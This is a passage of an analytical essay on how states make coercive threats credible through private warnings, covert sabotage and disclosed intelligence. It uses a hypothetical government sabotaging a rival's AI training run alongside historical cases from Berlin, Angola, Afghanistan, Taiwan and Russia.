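The size of a demand can signal resolve for a similar reason. Trager (2013), in *How the Scope of a Demand Conveys Resolve*, argues that a state which asks for a lot gives up some of its chance of getting a smaller concession without a fight, and a less resolved state would rather have that concession. For example, a sender may seem more serious if it demands a complete halt to training runs when it could easily have obtained a cap on their size. This holds only if a less resolved sender would have valued the cap and the target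 might well refuse the halt.

### Reasons to say nothing

Trager's model also implies that a highly resolved state may hide its resolve rather than send a private warning, because the target would use the warning to prepare. The state then behaves like an unresolved one to catch the target off guard, and war can follow even though the target would have given in had it known the state's resolve.

Trager was writing about war and alliances, but sabotage depends even more on surprise. Engineers who know that an attack is coming can disconnect control systems, store extra copies of the model elsewhere and replace staff they don't trust. A government fully prepared to wreck the run might therefore do so without warning. The target could infer very little from silence, and warnings might come disproportionately from governments that would prefer not to act.

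In *Dynamic Screening*, Noam Reich treats a crisis as a war of attrition in which either side can escalate, concede or wait, and waiting carries some penalty. In his account, the most resolved states don't find it worthwhile to wait, so they fight early. The least resolved concede early, for fear that the other side will lose patience first. Moderately resolved states keep talking, so as the talks drag on, each side comes to see the other as moderately resolved and its diplomatic efforts as a sign of hesitation.

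Reich and Trager can both be right about different stages of a dispute. A first private threat may reveal resolve because it risks a breach. By the fifth reminder, the breach has either happened or not, and the target has watched five deadlines pass. If both are right, a sender would do better to make one precise threat with a short deadline than to keep repeating a vague one.

### Words and deeds over Berlin

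All these arguments come from models and a few chosen cases. The most systematic historical test is of the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63, when Khrushchev repeatedly threatened Western access to West Berlin. Katagiri and Min digitised over 18,000 declassified documents to see which kinds of Soviet signal affected the White House. They used State Department cables to track what Soviet officials said in private, translations by the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, a branch of the CIA, to track what they said in public, and White House papers to see how American policymakers interpreted these statements.

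The researchers coded a document as expressing resolve if it conveyed, explicitly or implicitly, a willingness to use force over Berlin, either by closing off access or by fighting. They split the documents into 300-word passages, classified about 1,900 by hand and trained a statistical model to classify the rest. For actions, they searched the *New York Times* and found 91 hostile ones. Of these, 81 were delays of military convoys and transports, and the others included the building of the Wall and the shooting down of a plane. They then compared the number of signals each week with the number of White House documents in which officials perceived Soviet resolve.

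A draft from April 2018 reports the following coefficients. The published version revised the estimates but reached the same ranking.

| Soviet signal | Counting all statements | Counting only senior officials' statements |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile action | 0.244 | 0.274 |
| Private statement | 0.030 | 0.140 |
| Public statement | 0.001 | 0.068 |

In this kind of model, a coefficient of 0.274 means that each additional hostile action in a week was associated with about 32 per cent more White House documents that recorded perceptions of resolve. Each additional private threat from a senior official was associated with about 15 per cent more. For senior officials' public threats, the increase was about 7 per cent, and statistically it could easily be zero. The typical week had only two or three such documents, so even the larger increases are small in absolute terms.

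Katagiri and Min explain that public statements are weak signals because they are noisy. The broadcast service logged more than 10,700 Soviet items about Berlin, addressed at once to East Germans, Soviet citizens, allies and Washington. These items varied more in how threatening they were than the private messages did, and a listener could find support in them for almost any interpretation. The draft adds an example from the Yom Kippur War of October 1973, when Nixon put American forces on worldwide alert to show Moscow his resolve. Many Soviet leaders thought he was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

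The Berlin results are only partly encouraging for a covert coercer. The study counted an event as an action only if it appeared in the *New York Times*, so it includes no covert acts, and it was obvious who was behind the actions it does include. The study measures concern in White House files rather than compliance, and the West did not leave Berlin. It also infers influence from timing, but a cable and a worried memorandum from the same week might both have had some other cause. Still, private statements did better than public ones in this crisis, even though the audience-cost ranking put them last.

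Takei (2024), in *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats*, surveyed 1,203 US citizens about hypothetical crises, varying the details at random, and asked how likely a country was to stand firm. Both public and private threats made respondents think the country was more likely to do so. Public threats were slightly more effective.

The two findings are compatible. A survey respondent reads one clear threat and can consider what a leader would suffer for breaking a public promise, whereas an official in 1961 had to pick the threat out of thousands of broadcasts. Publicity may make a threat slightly more credible once the target has noticed and understood it, but privacy makes the threat easier to notice and understand.

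Audience costs also work only if the target perceives them. Fearon's motivating example was Kennedy's televised speech on the blockade of Cuba, yet historians have found little sign that Khrushchev took American domestic politics seriously. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) surveyed 1,404 Americans, who read about a country in dispute with the United States over a military base. When its leader made an empty threat, respondents expected his approval at home to be 28.6 percentage points lower than if he had made none. Whether the country was a democracy or a dictatorship made no significant difference. So ordinary people, at least, can see what a foreign leader risks by making a threat public. Democracies and autocracies alike would give up a real but modest advantage by keeping their threats private.

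### The nuclear warnings of 2022

In September 2022, as Russian forces retreated in north-eastern Ukraine, President Putin said that Russia would use all available means to defend its territory and that this was not a bluff. The *Washington Post* reported the next day that the United States had been privately warning Moscow for several months of grave consequences if it used a nuclear weapon. On 25 September Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, confirmed on television that the administration had given such warnings at very high levels. He spoke publicly only of "catastrophic consequences", but said the administration had described them in more detail in private. According to Bob Woodward's book *War* (2024), the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, told his Russian counterpart by telephone in October that if Russia made any use of nuclear weapons, the United States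 would reconsider all the restraints it had observed in Ukraine. In November the director of the CIA repeated the warning to the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service in Ankara.

Russia did not use a nuclear weapon. That outcome is a poor test of the theories behind private threats, even though the threats appear to have worked.

Only the details of the threat were private. Biden had also warned Putin publicly, and once Sullivan had described the messages on television, the administration would have suffered some political damage at home if it had done nothing. The damage would have been smaller because the administration never told the public what it had promised to do. An audience-cost theorist could therefore cite the case as support as easily as a critic could.

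Kurizaki argues that private threats can work because they let the target back down without public humiliation. This mattered little in 2022, because the United States was trying to deter Russia from using nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Putin could comply without visibly retreating, and in October he said that Russia had no need to use them.

Trager's condition was only partly met. Relations between the two countries were already so bad that a threat could do them little more harm, although Washington did risk provoking the escalation it wanted to prevent. Its reputation probably both helped and hurt. American officials had publicly and correctly predicted the invasion, which must have given them some credibility. But Biden had also ruled out sending American troops to fight in Ukraine, and Moscow could reasonably wonder whether that would change.

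Russia's restraint after the warnings is only weak evidence that they worked. Suppose, using invented figures, that Russia had a 10 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon if the warnings had no effect and a 2 per cent chance if they worked. Restraint would then be 90 per cent likely in the first case and 98 per cent likely in the second, so observing it hardly helps to tell them apart. Woodward reports that American intelligence at one point put the chance of nuclear use as high as 50 per cent. Even with that figure in place of the 10 per cent, restraint would be only about twice as likely if the warnings worked as if they had no effect.

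Putin had several other reasons not to use a nuclear weapon. A small one would have done limited damage to dispersed Ukrainian troops and might have contaminated land that Russia claimed as its own. China's leader, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons that November, and Russia depended on Chinese trade. American officials had feared that a rout at Kherson might lead Putin to use a nuclear weapon, but the Russian army withdrew most of its troops across the Dnipro, and newly mobilised soldiers steadied the front. Putin may also never have intended to carry out a nuclear strike.

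## When does a covert action show resolve, and when does it show weakness?

A government that wrecks a cooling system has gone further than one that only writes a note, because it has used money and skill and risked being caught by the target. If a government that cared little about the training run would not have done this, the sabotage gives the target some reason to expect further action. But the sender also chose to act in secret when stronger measures were available, and the target may conclude that it was unwilling to accept the consequences of using them.

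### Three kinds of cost

Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue that covert action can show resolve because the sponsor commits resources it cannot recover, risks escalation by its rival and takes a political risk at home. The target needs different information to recognize resolve in each of these three ways.

Sunk resources are the money, weapons and agents that the sponsor cannot get back. The target must see enough of the operation to estimate how much the sponsor has committed. This is fairly easy in a guerrilla war, because the target's troops capture rifles and its spies hear the recipients boast. After an attack on a data centre, the estimate depends on what the engineers find. Malicious code written for one rare type of cooling controller suggests a large team and long preparation, whereas sabotage by a bribed technician using hand tools does not.

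A sponsor that risks escalation, or harsher retaliation by its rival, shows resolve only if the target believes the sponsor expected to be identified. An operation designed never to be traced to its sponsor shows skill, but no willingness to face retaliation. The habits of covert conflict also reduce the risk of escalation. Carson told E-International Relations that intervening becomes less dangerous when rivals keep each other's secrets, so governments may intervene more readily. Military Strategy Magazine makes a similar point about Afghanistan, where Moscow had few ways to retaliate against American and Pakistani support for the rebels as long as certain red lines held.

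The domestic risk is the scandal that would follow exposure. To recognize this risk, the target must know something about the sponsor's politics. In a passage that O'Rourke quotes, Carson and Yarhi-Milo say that a leader who acts despite serious opposition at home looks "more hawkish and risk-acceptant than domestic political rivals". There is evidence that American presidents take this risk seriously. *Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress* (Nedal and Schramm, 2025) compared the share of each year's congressional debate that concerned intelligence oversight with the start of covert attempts at regime change between 1947 and 1989. In its model, a new operation was less than a third as likely when that share was near the top of its range as when it was near the bottom. A president who goes ahead in a year of close scrutiny is therefore doing something that presidents usually avoid. A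 dictator with a compliant parliament faces much less of this risk, so he can show less resolve by accepting it.

### How large must the cost be?

Suppose being believed is worth 50 to a resolved sender and 20 to a bluffer, which has less at stake. Whether the target can learn anything from an operation depends on how much the sender gives up to carry it out.

| Cost of the operation | Resolved sender's net gain | Bluffer's net gain | What the target can infer |
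|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 10 | Nothing, since both would act |
| 30 | 20 | −10 | The sender is resolved |
| 60 | −10 | −40 | Neither would act just to be believed |

Any cost between 20 and 50 distinguishes a resolved sender from a bluffer. Below 20, the bluffer can imitate the resolved sender, so the operation is no more informative than a note. Similarly, only high sunk costs improved credibility in Quek's experiments.

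Secrecy complicates this calculation in two ways. First, the target may miss the signal. If the target has an even chance of noticing it, the expected benefit of sending it is 25 for the resolved sender and 10 for the bluffer, so an operation costing 30 is no longer worthwhile for either. Only an operation costing between 10 and 25 would distinguish them.

The other complication is that sabotage is useful even if nobody takes it as a signal. Suppose the delay to the training run is worth 15 to either type of sender. A bluffer who loses 30 by carrying out the operation now gains 35 instead of 20 and comes out 5 ahead, so the operation no longer separates the two types. The loss would have to exceed 35 to do so. This is awkward for a coercer, because the more damage an operation does, the less it shows beyond a wish to do damage. A target that wants to judge resolve should look for expense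 or danger that the sabotage did not require.

### Angola, 1975

In case studies of Angola and Afghanistan, Carson and Yarhi-Milo found that all three kinds of cost influenced what rivals and local partners concluded about resolve. They used process tracing, which means following a decision step by step and checking what the participants knew and concluded at each stage. American documents from 1975 show how this worked in Angola and where it failed.

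Portugal was about to give up Angola, and three movements were fighting to rule it. The Soviet Union and Cuba backed Agostinho Neto's MPLA. The United States secretly backed Holden Roberto's FNLA and Jonas Savimbi's UNITA, and by the end of November it had committed about $32 million. It moved weapons through neighbouring Zaire and tried to involve Zambia. According to the writer William Blum, CIA director William Colby agreed when Congressman Les Aspin suggested to him that Washington had chosen its side because the Soviets had chosen the other.

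The planners mainly wanted to win. "Our purpose is not to spend dollars, but to prevail," Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told the committee that supervised covert action on 8 August, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1975). The same minutes show how a secret programme can become visible to a rival. One official worried about a report that Roberto was talking jubilantly about what he was getting. Colby said that the CIA was publicising Soviet arms deliveries everywhere except in the United States. The Soviets could therefore also see that the United States was tracking their deliveries.

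The records also show that officials expected all three costs and tried to limit them. *Talking Points for Secretary Kissinger* (1975), drafted in June and held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, described American interests in Angola as important but "by no means vital". The historian Piero Gleijeses, in Jacobin's *Henry in Angola* (2024), thinks Kissinger wanted a cheap way to restore American prestige after Vietnam. Colby warned President Ford that the Soviets would match any aid. He also proposed sending the recipients money to buy their own weapons because, as Nedal and Schramm quote him, "I'm scared of the Congress on this." The domestic risk was real enough to make the operation smaller. A Soviet analyst who saw only the modest American effort could not easily have told whether Ford cared little about Angola or feared the Senate.

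By late autumn Cuban troops were fighting for the MPLA, and South African troops had invaded Angola on the other side. The administration then began to warn Moscow openly as well as giving covert aid. In a speech reproduced in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Kissinger said the United States would insist on "reciprocity and restraint" in its relations with Moscow. On 9 December Ford met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in the Oval Office, and the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975) lists Angola among the subjects. Kissinger later told a Senate subcommittee that the Soviet Union halted its airlift to Angola that same day and did not resume it until 24 December. On 18 December, according to the White House record, he told Ford that Congress was about to undercut the administration "at the very moment when the Soviets begin to blink". The Senate voted the next day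 to end the aid; Time reported that only $37 million was at stake.

If Kissinger was right, this was probably the closest either conflict came to testing whether a state would comply with a secret threat. But the pause lasted about two weeks and had several possible causes. Moscow had received public warnings, a private warning and evidence of covert aid, and the airlift could also have stopped for reasons unrelated to diplomacy. Cuba had sent its first combat troops on its own initiative, so they might have stayed even if Moscow had decided to comply.

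The Senate vote also shows a weakness in the argument from domestic risk. Ford had defied his critics, as a resolved leader should, but they then took away the means to continue. A rival who sees a leader take a political risk learns that the leader is willing to go on, but not whether the leader will be able to. In January 1976 Kissinger complained to a French official that Cuba could send 10,000 men while the United States was "unable to even send money". South Africa, the local partner, also concluded that the United States lacked resolve. Its defence minister, P. W. Botha, said two years later that the Americans had left his country in the lurch.

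### Afghanistan, 1979 and after

The American programme in Afghanistan began on 3 July 1979, six months before the Soviet invasion, when President Carter authorised up to $695,000 for rebels fighting the country's communist government. This was about 2 per cent of what Ford had spent in Angola. By mid-August the CIA had allocated most of it for cash, medical equipment and radio transmitters, which Pakistan's intelligence service passed on. *How Carter's covert aid to Afghan rebels redefined his foreign policy record* reports that officials had considered supplying arms but feared that this would "provoke vigorous Soviet countermeasures".

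By Carson and Yarhi-Milo's logic, Moscow should have concluded from that choice that Washington wanted to avoid the risk of escalation. America's friends may have found it more encouraging. The historian Conor Tobin, whose research Farivar summarises, thinks the aid demonstrated American resolve to Pakistan and Saudi Arabia when both were worried about declining American influence. The Pakistanis wanted to know whether the United States would do anything at all, and a few radios were enough to show that it would, whereas the Soviets would have wanted to know how far it would go.

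Some scholars think the Carter administration hoped to provoke a Soviet invasion. They rely heavily on a 1998 interview in which Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, appeared to say that the administration had knowingly made one more likely by sending the aid. Brzezinski later disputed the interview's accuracy. Tobin finds no sign of a trap in the declassified documents and considers American policy marginal to the Soviet decision. The aid was not a coercive threat on either account. If Brzezinski was setting a trap, he wanted the invasion that a threat would have been meant to deter. If Tobin is right, officials wanted to counter Soviet influence and hoped that Moscow would not react.

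Soviet commandos killed the Afghan president, Hafizullah Amin, on 27 December. The next day Carter authorised weapons and training for the rebels, and the first arms reached Pakistan in less than two weeks. This was more informative than the summer's aid because the United States moved quickly from non-lethal supplies to weapons and accepted the danger it had avoided in July. Under President Reagan the programme grew to several hundred million dollars a year. Moscow could roughly estimate that spending from its effects on the battlefield.

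The Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan in 1989 is weak evidence that secret coercive threats work, even though Washington had demanded it throughout the war. The demand was public, and by 1985, according to Nedal and Schramm, the programme had lost "all but the pretense of deniability". The weapons also hurt the Soviet army directly for nine years, so Moscow may have left because of its losses, even if it also learned a good deal about American resolve.

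The two conflicts therefore support only the claim that governments can infer from secret arms shipments that a rival cares about the conflict. Carson and Yarhi-Milo sought to explain those inferences, and they did not test whether targets complied after receiving a specific secret demand with a deadline. Their cases also involve aid that continued for months or years, which gave rivals far more evidence than one act of sabotage would.

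### Does secrecy reveal reluctance?

O'Rourke accepts that covert action involves all three kinds of cost, but points out that overt action usually involves more of each. A secret war is cheaper than an open one, and the government does not have to account for the money in public. States often choose secrecy to reduce the danger of escalation. And a leader who hides an operation from voters may be planning to abandon it if they find out. Richard Helms, a former CIA director, said that covert actions were designed so that they "did not explode in the President's face". A rival could reasonably ask why a determined president would need that protection. The Modern War Institute's *The Appeal of Covert Action* also notes that overt intervention is generally riskier and, if it goes well, signals strength and resolve.

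Carson and Yarhi-Milo reply that overt action is often the wrong comparison. When domestic politics or some other constraint rules out open force, the target knows this and compares the covert operation with diplomacy or doing nothing.

Whether a covert operation makes the sender look resolved or weak can depend on whether it could have attacked openly, as an invented example shows. Suppose the target thinks the dispute could be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the sender, with every value equally likely, so its average guess is 50. A covert operation costs 10 and an open attack costs 60, but open attack works so much better that any sender who values the dispute at more than 60 would choose it. If the target discovers a covert operation, it can infer that the dispute is worth between 10 and 60 to the sender. Its average guess falls to 35, so the sender looks weaker than before it acted. If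 open attack was never possible, the target can infer only that the value is above 10, and its average guess rises to 55. If the covert operation cost 30 instead, the average would be 45 when open attack was possible and 65 when it was not.

This reply is sound if the target believes that open force is out of the question. O'Rourke's research suggests that this is true only of some cases. She counted 66 covert American attempts at regime change during the Cold War and 6 overt ones. In operations against the Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies, the United States ruled out open intervention because it might start a world war, and a target could easily see that. In most of the others, American leaders could have invaded and knew that an invasion was more likely to succeed, but the stakes were too low to justify sending troops. Her examples are Guatemala in 1954 and Chile between 1964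 and 1973. A Guatemalan officer who took the secrecy as a sign that the United States would not invade would have been right, although the covert operation alone was enough to bring down his government.

Angola falls between these groups. After Vietnam, nobody expected Ford to send an army, which supports the argument, but the June talking points suggest he might not have sent one even if he could have. Afghanistan fits the argument much better, since an open war with Soviet forces could have become nuclear. Even there, Carter had stronger covert options in July 1979 and chose a weak one. A target can compare a covert operation with other covert operations as well as with open war.

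A constraint that makes the sender look more determined may also limit what it can threaten. The sender that stopped the training run could say that it would have bombed the data centre if not for the danger of nuclear war. The target might believe this and conclude that it need only fear more sabotage, not bombs. If a sender looks determined for acting covertly because open force is impossible, it cannot also expect the target to fear open force. It has to threaten something it can still do covertly, and convince the target that it has kept the means to do it.

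### Showing a capability without losing it

A state could try to convince its target by showing it the means to carry out the threat, but some military capabilities work only while they are secret. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long 2020) explains that revealing such a capability lets rivals take countermeasures, while hiding it leaves them "unaware of, and unimpressed by, the real balance of power".

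Earlier scholars mostly concluded that states have little reason to reveal these capabilities. Green and Long think this is less true of long peacetime rivalries, in which a state may gain more from impressing its rival now than from surprising it in a war that may never come. They expect states to be more willing to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it, and so replace what they lose, or if the rival may be unable to counter it even after learning about it. In *Correspondence*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss the further risk that the technology will spread.

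Secret access to a data centre would often fail both tests. Suppose the sender got in through a maintenance account and proves it by describing the account to the target. The target's engineers can close the account that afternoon. If that was the only way in, the sender has proved that it could have carried out the threat but no longer can. With four independent ways in, it can give up one and keep three, but the target has seen only one and has to take the others on trust. The sender might do better to reveal a weakness that takes months to repair, such as a flaw built into thousands of installed controllers, because the target could know about it and still be exposed at the deadline.

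Unused access could be a persuasive signal if the sender could show it safely. It partly resembles the recoverable costs that improved credibility in Quek's experiments, even when those costs were low. The sender gets a return on its investment only by using the access, so it has an incentive to use it. An attack that is already over gives the sender no such incentive.

### What secrecy can convey about intentions

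A coercer also has to convince the target that it will stop if the target complies, and secrecy affects that promise too. *Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022) examines when a state's friendly behaviour is evidence of friendly intentions. It argues that a hostile state risks punishment or weakens its own policy when it pretends to be friendly, whereas scholars have usually treated friendly behaviour as cheap talk that a state can keep up while it prepares to attack. Officials who plan a hostile policy have to talk to one another, and outsiders may overhear them and punish the state. If the state restricts this communication, the policy suffers because the people carrying it out know too little.

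For example, suppose a hostile state would gain 40 from a secret plan and lose 100 if others discovered it. If officials discuss the plan normally, the chance of discovery is 60 per cent, and the state can expect to lose 20 overall. Strict secrecy cuts the chance to 10 per cent, but the resulting confusion among officials loses the state another 35, so it can still expect to lose 5. It would do better to drop the plan, so a rival that sees no sign of hostility can be fairly confident that there is none. If the loss from confusion were only 10, the state could expect to gain 20 by going ahead, and the rival could infer nothing from seeing no sign of hostility.

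The key factor in this model is how hard it is for a government to hide its policymaking. Yoder and Spaniel illustrate the argument with German attempts at reassurance in July 1914. On 5 July the Kaiser promised Austria-Hungary his support against Serbia, and the next day he left for his usual summer cruise off Norway. For much of the month, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, kept hoping that Germany would restrain Austria-Hungary.

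The argument concerns reassurance, but it creates a problem for states that threaten through sabotage. A government whose secrets normally leak could reassure a rival by showing no sign of hostile plans. One that has just spent two years secretly preparing to wreck a data centre has shown that it can hide a hostile plan and is willing to accept the burdens of doing so. If it then promises to leave the target alone, the target has little reason to be reassured when nothing further happens.

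## What does it add to show the target secret intelligence?

A government making a private threat can include something its spies have found out. It might quote an internal document, or name a supplier that the target has never mentioned in public. Such details could persuade the target of any of three things. They are good evidence that the sender knows about the target's project, fair evidence that the sender would notice if the work stopped and later resumed, and usually poor evidence that the sender caused an earlier fault.

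A state can easily show what it knows because the target can check the facts. An ambassador might tell a premier that one of the premier's laboratories has been negotiating with a certain foreign firm. The premier can ask the laboratory, so he doesn't have to trust the ambassador or learn how the ambassador found out.

A stolen document proves only that somebody had access on the day of the theft. The target may since have closed the leak, so the document doesn't show that the sender would notice if the work resumed. Catching the target several times, by different means, is more persuasive. The sender doesn't need to be certain of detecting a resumption, though. If the target would gain 10 by resuming undetected and lose 40 if caught, resuming is worthwhile on average only when the chance of detection is below 20 per cent.

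The target's staff can't tell whether a claim to have caused a fault is true. They can confirm that the sender has the details right, but the sender could have learned them from the engineers' incident report.

### How much does a correct detail prove?

Michael Poznansky and Evan Perkoski, who study why attackers claim or deny responsibility, note in War on the Rocks that a perpetrator can leave a signature or privately identify itself to the victim. The victim then has to decide whether to believe a claim that an impostor might also make.

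Bayes' rule, the standard way to work out how far evidence should change a belief, also underlies the earlier example of the forged maintenance login. It combines the belief held beforehand with how likely the evidence would be if that belief were true and if it were false. Call the message M, and call C the claim that the sender caused the fault. The probability of C once M has arrived is then

P(C | M) = P(M | C) × P(C) ÷ [P(M | C) × P(C) + P(M | not C) × P(not C)]

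In an invented example, the target's leaders at first see a 2 per cent chance that the sender caused the fault. They then receive a message containing details that never became public. They think the sender would be 50 per cent likely to send it if guilty and 1 per cent likely if innocent. The first figure is only 50 per cent because a culprit might well stay silent. The formula now puts the chance that the sender caused the fault at 0.01 ÷ 0.0198, or about 50 per cent.

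Counting makes the result easier to see. Imagine 10,000 faults of this kind.

| | Sender caused it | Sender did not | Share caused by the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faults | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Sender shows inside knowledge afterwards | 100 | 98 | about 50% |
| Sender shows knowledge beforehand | 100 | about 5 | about 95% |

A sender rarely writes such a message about a fault it didn't cause. But those faults so outnumber the ones it did cause that false claims are about as common as true ones.

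The last row assumes that the sender would show advance knowledge of only 0.05 per cent of the faults it didn't cause, because there is no incident report for a spy to copy until the fault has happened. It also assumes that a guilty sender would reveal its knowledge in advance half the time, which is a high estimate because a warning gives the engineers a chance to prevent the fault. If a guilty sender did so only one time in twenty, there would be 10 true cases against 5 false ones, and the target could be only about 67 per cent sure that the sender caused the fault.

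The target's starting belief matters just as much. Leaders who already saw a 20 per cent chance that the sender was responsible would be about 93 per cent sure after the ordinary message alone. The same message might therefore convince a government on bad terms with the sender but leave a friendlier one in doubt.

Proof of authorship also gives the target someone to retaliate against. A sender doesn't need that proof if it is threatening something other than sabotage, such as withdrawing trade or protection. It then has to show only what it knows, although even that can harm the sender.

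### The disclosure dilemma

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) argues that states often want to reveal intelligence about other states' violations of international rules, but hold back for fear of exposing sources and methods. Their *Secrets in Global Governance* calls the political gain from proving a violation an "incrimination benefit". An "adaptation cost" is the harm the discloser suffers when others change their behaviour in response. A state faces a dilemma only when disclosure would bring both.

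Carnegie and Carson give the example of Germany releasing photographs its drones had taken over the former Yugoslavia, which alerted Serbian leaders, who then destroyed mass graves to get rid of the evidence. President Kennedy gained enormous support when he published photographs of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but in a March 1963 memorandum they quote, the CIA complained that "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

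Removing sensitive details from intelligence protects the source but makes the claim less believable. Good Authority's *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations* describes how, in 2019, the US Defense Intelligence Agency accused Russia of secret nuclear tests without offering evidence, and Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the accusation as groundless.

Carnegie and Carson mainly study how to persuade many governments at once, and they set aside intelligence used as leverage in private talks between two governments. In private, the sender can leave out much of the evidence a sceptical public would want, because the target knows whether the accusation is true. But the target is also the government best placed to close the security gap that exposed the information. Carnegie and Carson propose that the informed state give the details to an international organisation,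 which can vet them in confidence and publish only its conclusions. That would not help a coercer that wants to impress the target with the details.

Carnegie and Carson give another reason to confront a violator privately. They argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicity can weaken the rules it is meant to defend, because it makes cheating look more common and the violator look more threatening to other states. Publicity was a concern with Taiwan in the 1970s because the United States was trying to improve relations with Beijing, and news of a Taiwanese bomb project could have wrecked the attempt.

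### Taiwan, 1976–78

In mid-1976 American embassies reported that Taiwan was negotiating to buy a plant for reprocessing spent reactor fuel, which would let it extract plutonium for bombs. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) follows the dispute through declassified cables. By September the State Department believed it had "conclusive evidence" that Taiwan's Institute for Nuclear Energy Research was secretly trying to acquire the technology. Ambassador Leonard Unger demanded that "no reprocessing take place on Taiwan". Premier Chiang Ching-kuo tried to obscure the issue, then promised to discontinue the work.

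Two months later Unger told Taiwan's ambassador in Washington, James Shen, that Taiwan might be breaking its promise. When Shen asked what he had learned, Unger declined to elaborate because his information was still very general, according to the State Department's *ROC Nuclear Intentions*. That may have been true, or he may have been protecting a source, but either way the accusation was too vague for Shen to check.

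In January 1977 Washington learned that the institute was in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing. A team of American experts then visited the institute and explained which kinds of research the United States objected to. The institute's leaders "sat in deep silence for several minutes". Soon afterwards an official, probably an international inspector, reported finding an unsafeguarded exit port in the research reactor's fuel pond.

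Unger brought Chiang much more exact terms on 28 March. Taiwan had to end all work leading to weapons-usable material, suspend the research reactor and hand over its plutonium. Unger's script cited the American team's finding that much of the institute's research had more to do with explosives than with power. Taiwan had let the team in, so citing the team's findings probably revealed little about American spying. Unger had asked Washington beforehand what to say if Chiang wanted to see the evidence.

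The State Department record shows that Taiwan accepted on 12 April with one minor exception. At the end of the month, Brzezinski told President Carter that the institute had orders to end its heavy-water project and close the laboratory that could produce small amounts of plutonium. The reactor also stopped, officially for routine maintenance. Only a few people at the institute knew that this was a cover story.

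The Americans also offered to let Taiwan restart the reactor. The State Department's *The Taiwan Research Reactor* set out the terms, which included safeguards and an acceptable research programme.

Suspicion returned in the summer of 1978, when another American team found signs of research on enriching uranium with lasers. The State Department's *Follow-up to Nuclear Team Visit* (1978) contains Secretary of State Cyrus Vance's letter to Chiang, by then president. Vance wrote that the research had put American nuclear exports in doubt, including a pending licence for new power reactors, and that another such case might end them. He also gave Chiang an excuse by saying the Americans had found no deliberate attempt to get round the agreement.

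Under the accompanying instructions, Unger was to quote the clause of the secret agreement that the work would almost unavoidably violate. If Chiang asked what other research worried Washington, Unger was to repeat the warning about exports and ask for a review of all nuclear research on the island. This avoided revealing the limits of what the Americans knew and obliged Chiang to examine all the research, though he might not have known what would satisfy them. Unger had never seen him so annoyed, but within a week Chiang declared that his government "has no intention whatsoever to develop nuclear weapons".

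### Taiwan, 1988

The programme resumed anyway. In January 1988 the CIA secretly moved Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the institute's deputy director and a CIA informant, to the United States with his family while they were on holiday. The Americans could then use what he had told them without endangering him, but they no longer had him inside the institute.

American officials then visited the site and found a hot cell, a shielded chamber for handling highly radioactive material. Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium, but the cell violated Taiwan's earlier promises. Washington insisted that Taiwan dismantle the cell, shut down the research reactor and sign a new memorandum renouncing weapons research. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that by March Taiwan had stopped building a secret plutonium plant. Papers listed in the National Archives' *ISCAP Decisions Table 2014* (2014)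 concern the reactor's decommissioning and the shipment of heavy water from Taiwan to the United States that spring.

It is hard to say how much of this success came from showing Taiwan what the Americans knew. President Chiang had died that January, and ABC 17 News reports that the Reagan administration used the opportunity to press his reformist successor, Lee Teng-hui. Chang's departure may also have hurt the programme directly. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, says his removal forced Taiwan to move its research away from weapons.

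Taiwan is nevertheless the better documented of the two cases in which a sender used secret knowledge to change what a target did. It offers less support for the claim that such changes last. The United States caught Taiwan in 1976, 1977 and 1978, and the institute still built a hot cell. Taiwanese officials may have thought they could avoid detection the next time. They may also have doubted that the United States would cut off exports over research that stopped short of a bomb.

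The case is hard to apply elsewhere mainly because Taiwan depended on American protection and nuclear supplies. Burr (1999), in *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976*, contrasts it with mainland China, where embargoes had failed and President Johnson had judged an attack on the bomb programme too risky. Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, likewise finds that the success of such American requests tends to depend most on how vital the target considers its relationship with Washington. Taiwan was also unusually easy to watch, because foreign diplomats and members of its own elite passed information to the Americans. Even with these advantages, the high-level approaches of the 1970s met with "incomplete success", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2007), which saw little in them to suggest quick results with Iran.

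### The parcel fires of 2024

Russia in 2024 did not depend on the United States in this way. That July, parcels sent from Lithuania caught fire at a depot near Birmingham, in a truck in Poland and at Leipzig airport, just before being loaded onto a plane. Euromaidan Press' *Russian military intel hid fire bombs in sex toy parcels* (2026) reports that the devices were hidden in massage pillows and erotic electronics, and that European and British authorities link them to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Governments were more guarded at first, and a German alert to freight companies that August did not mention Russia, according to DW's *Germany warns over incendiary devices in freight*.

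The Americans already knew more than the alert disclosed. LRT's *Biden's aides warned Putin about sending incendiary parcels from Vilnius* (2025), citing the *New York Times*, reports that in August the White House received secret intelligence that the operation was meant to learn how to move such parcels and start fires aboard aircraft. American intelligence had learned of a sabotage plan in which it had no part, so even showing knowledge of an attack beforehand cannot quite prove responsibility for it.

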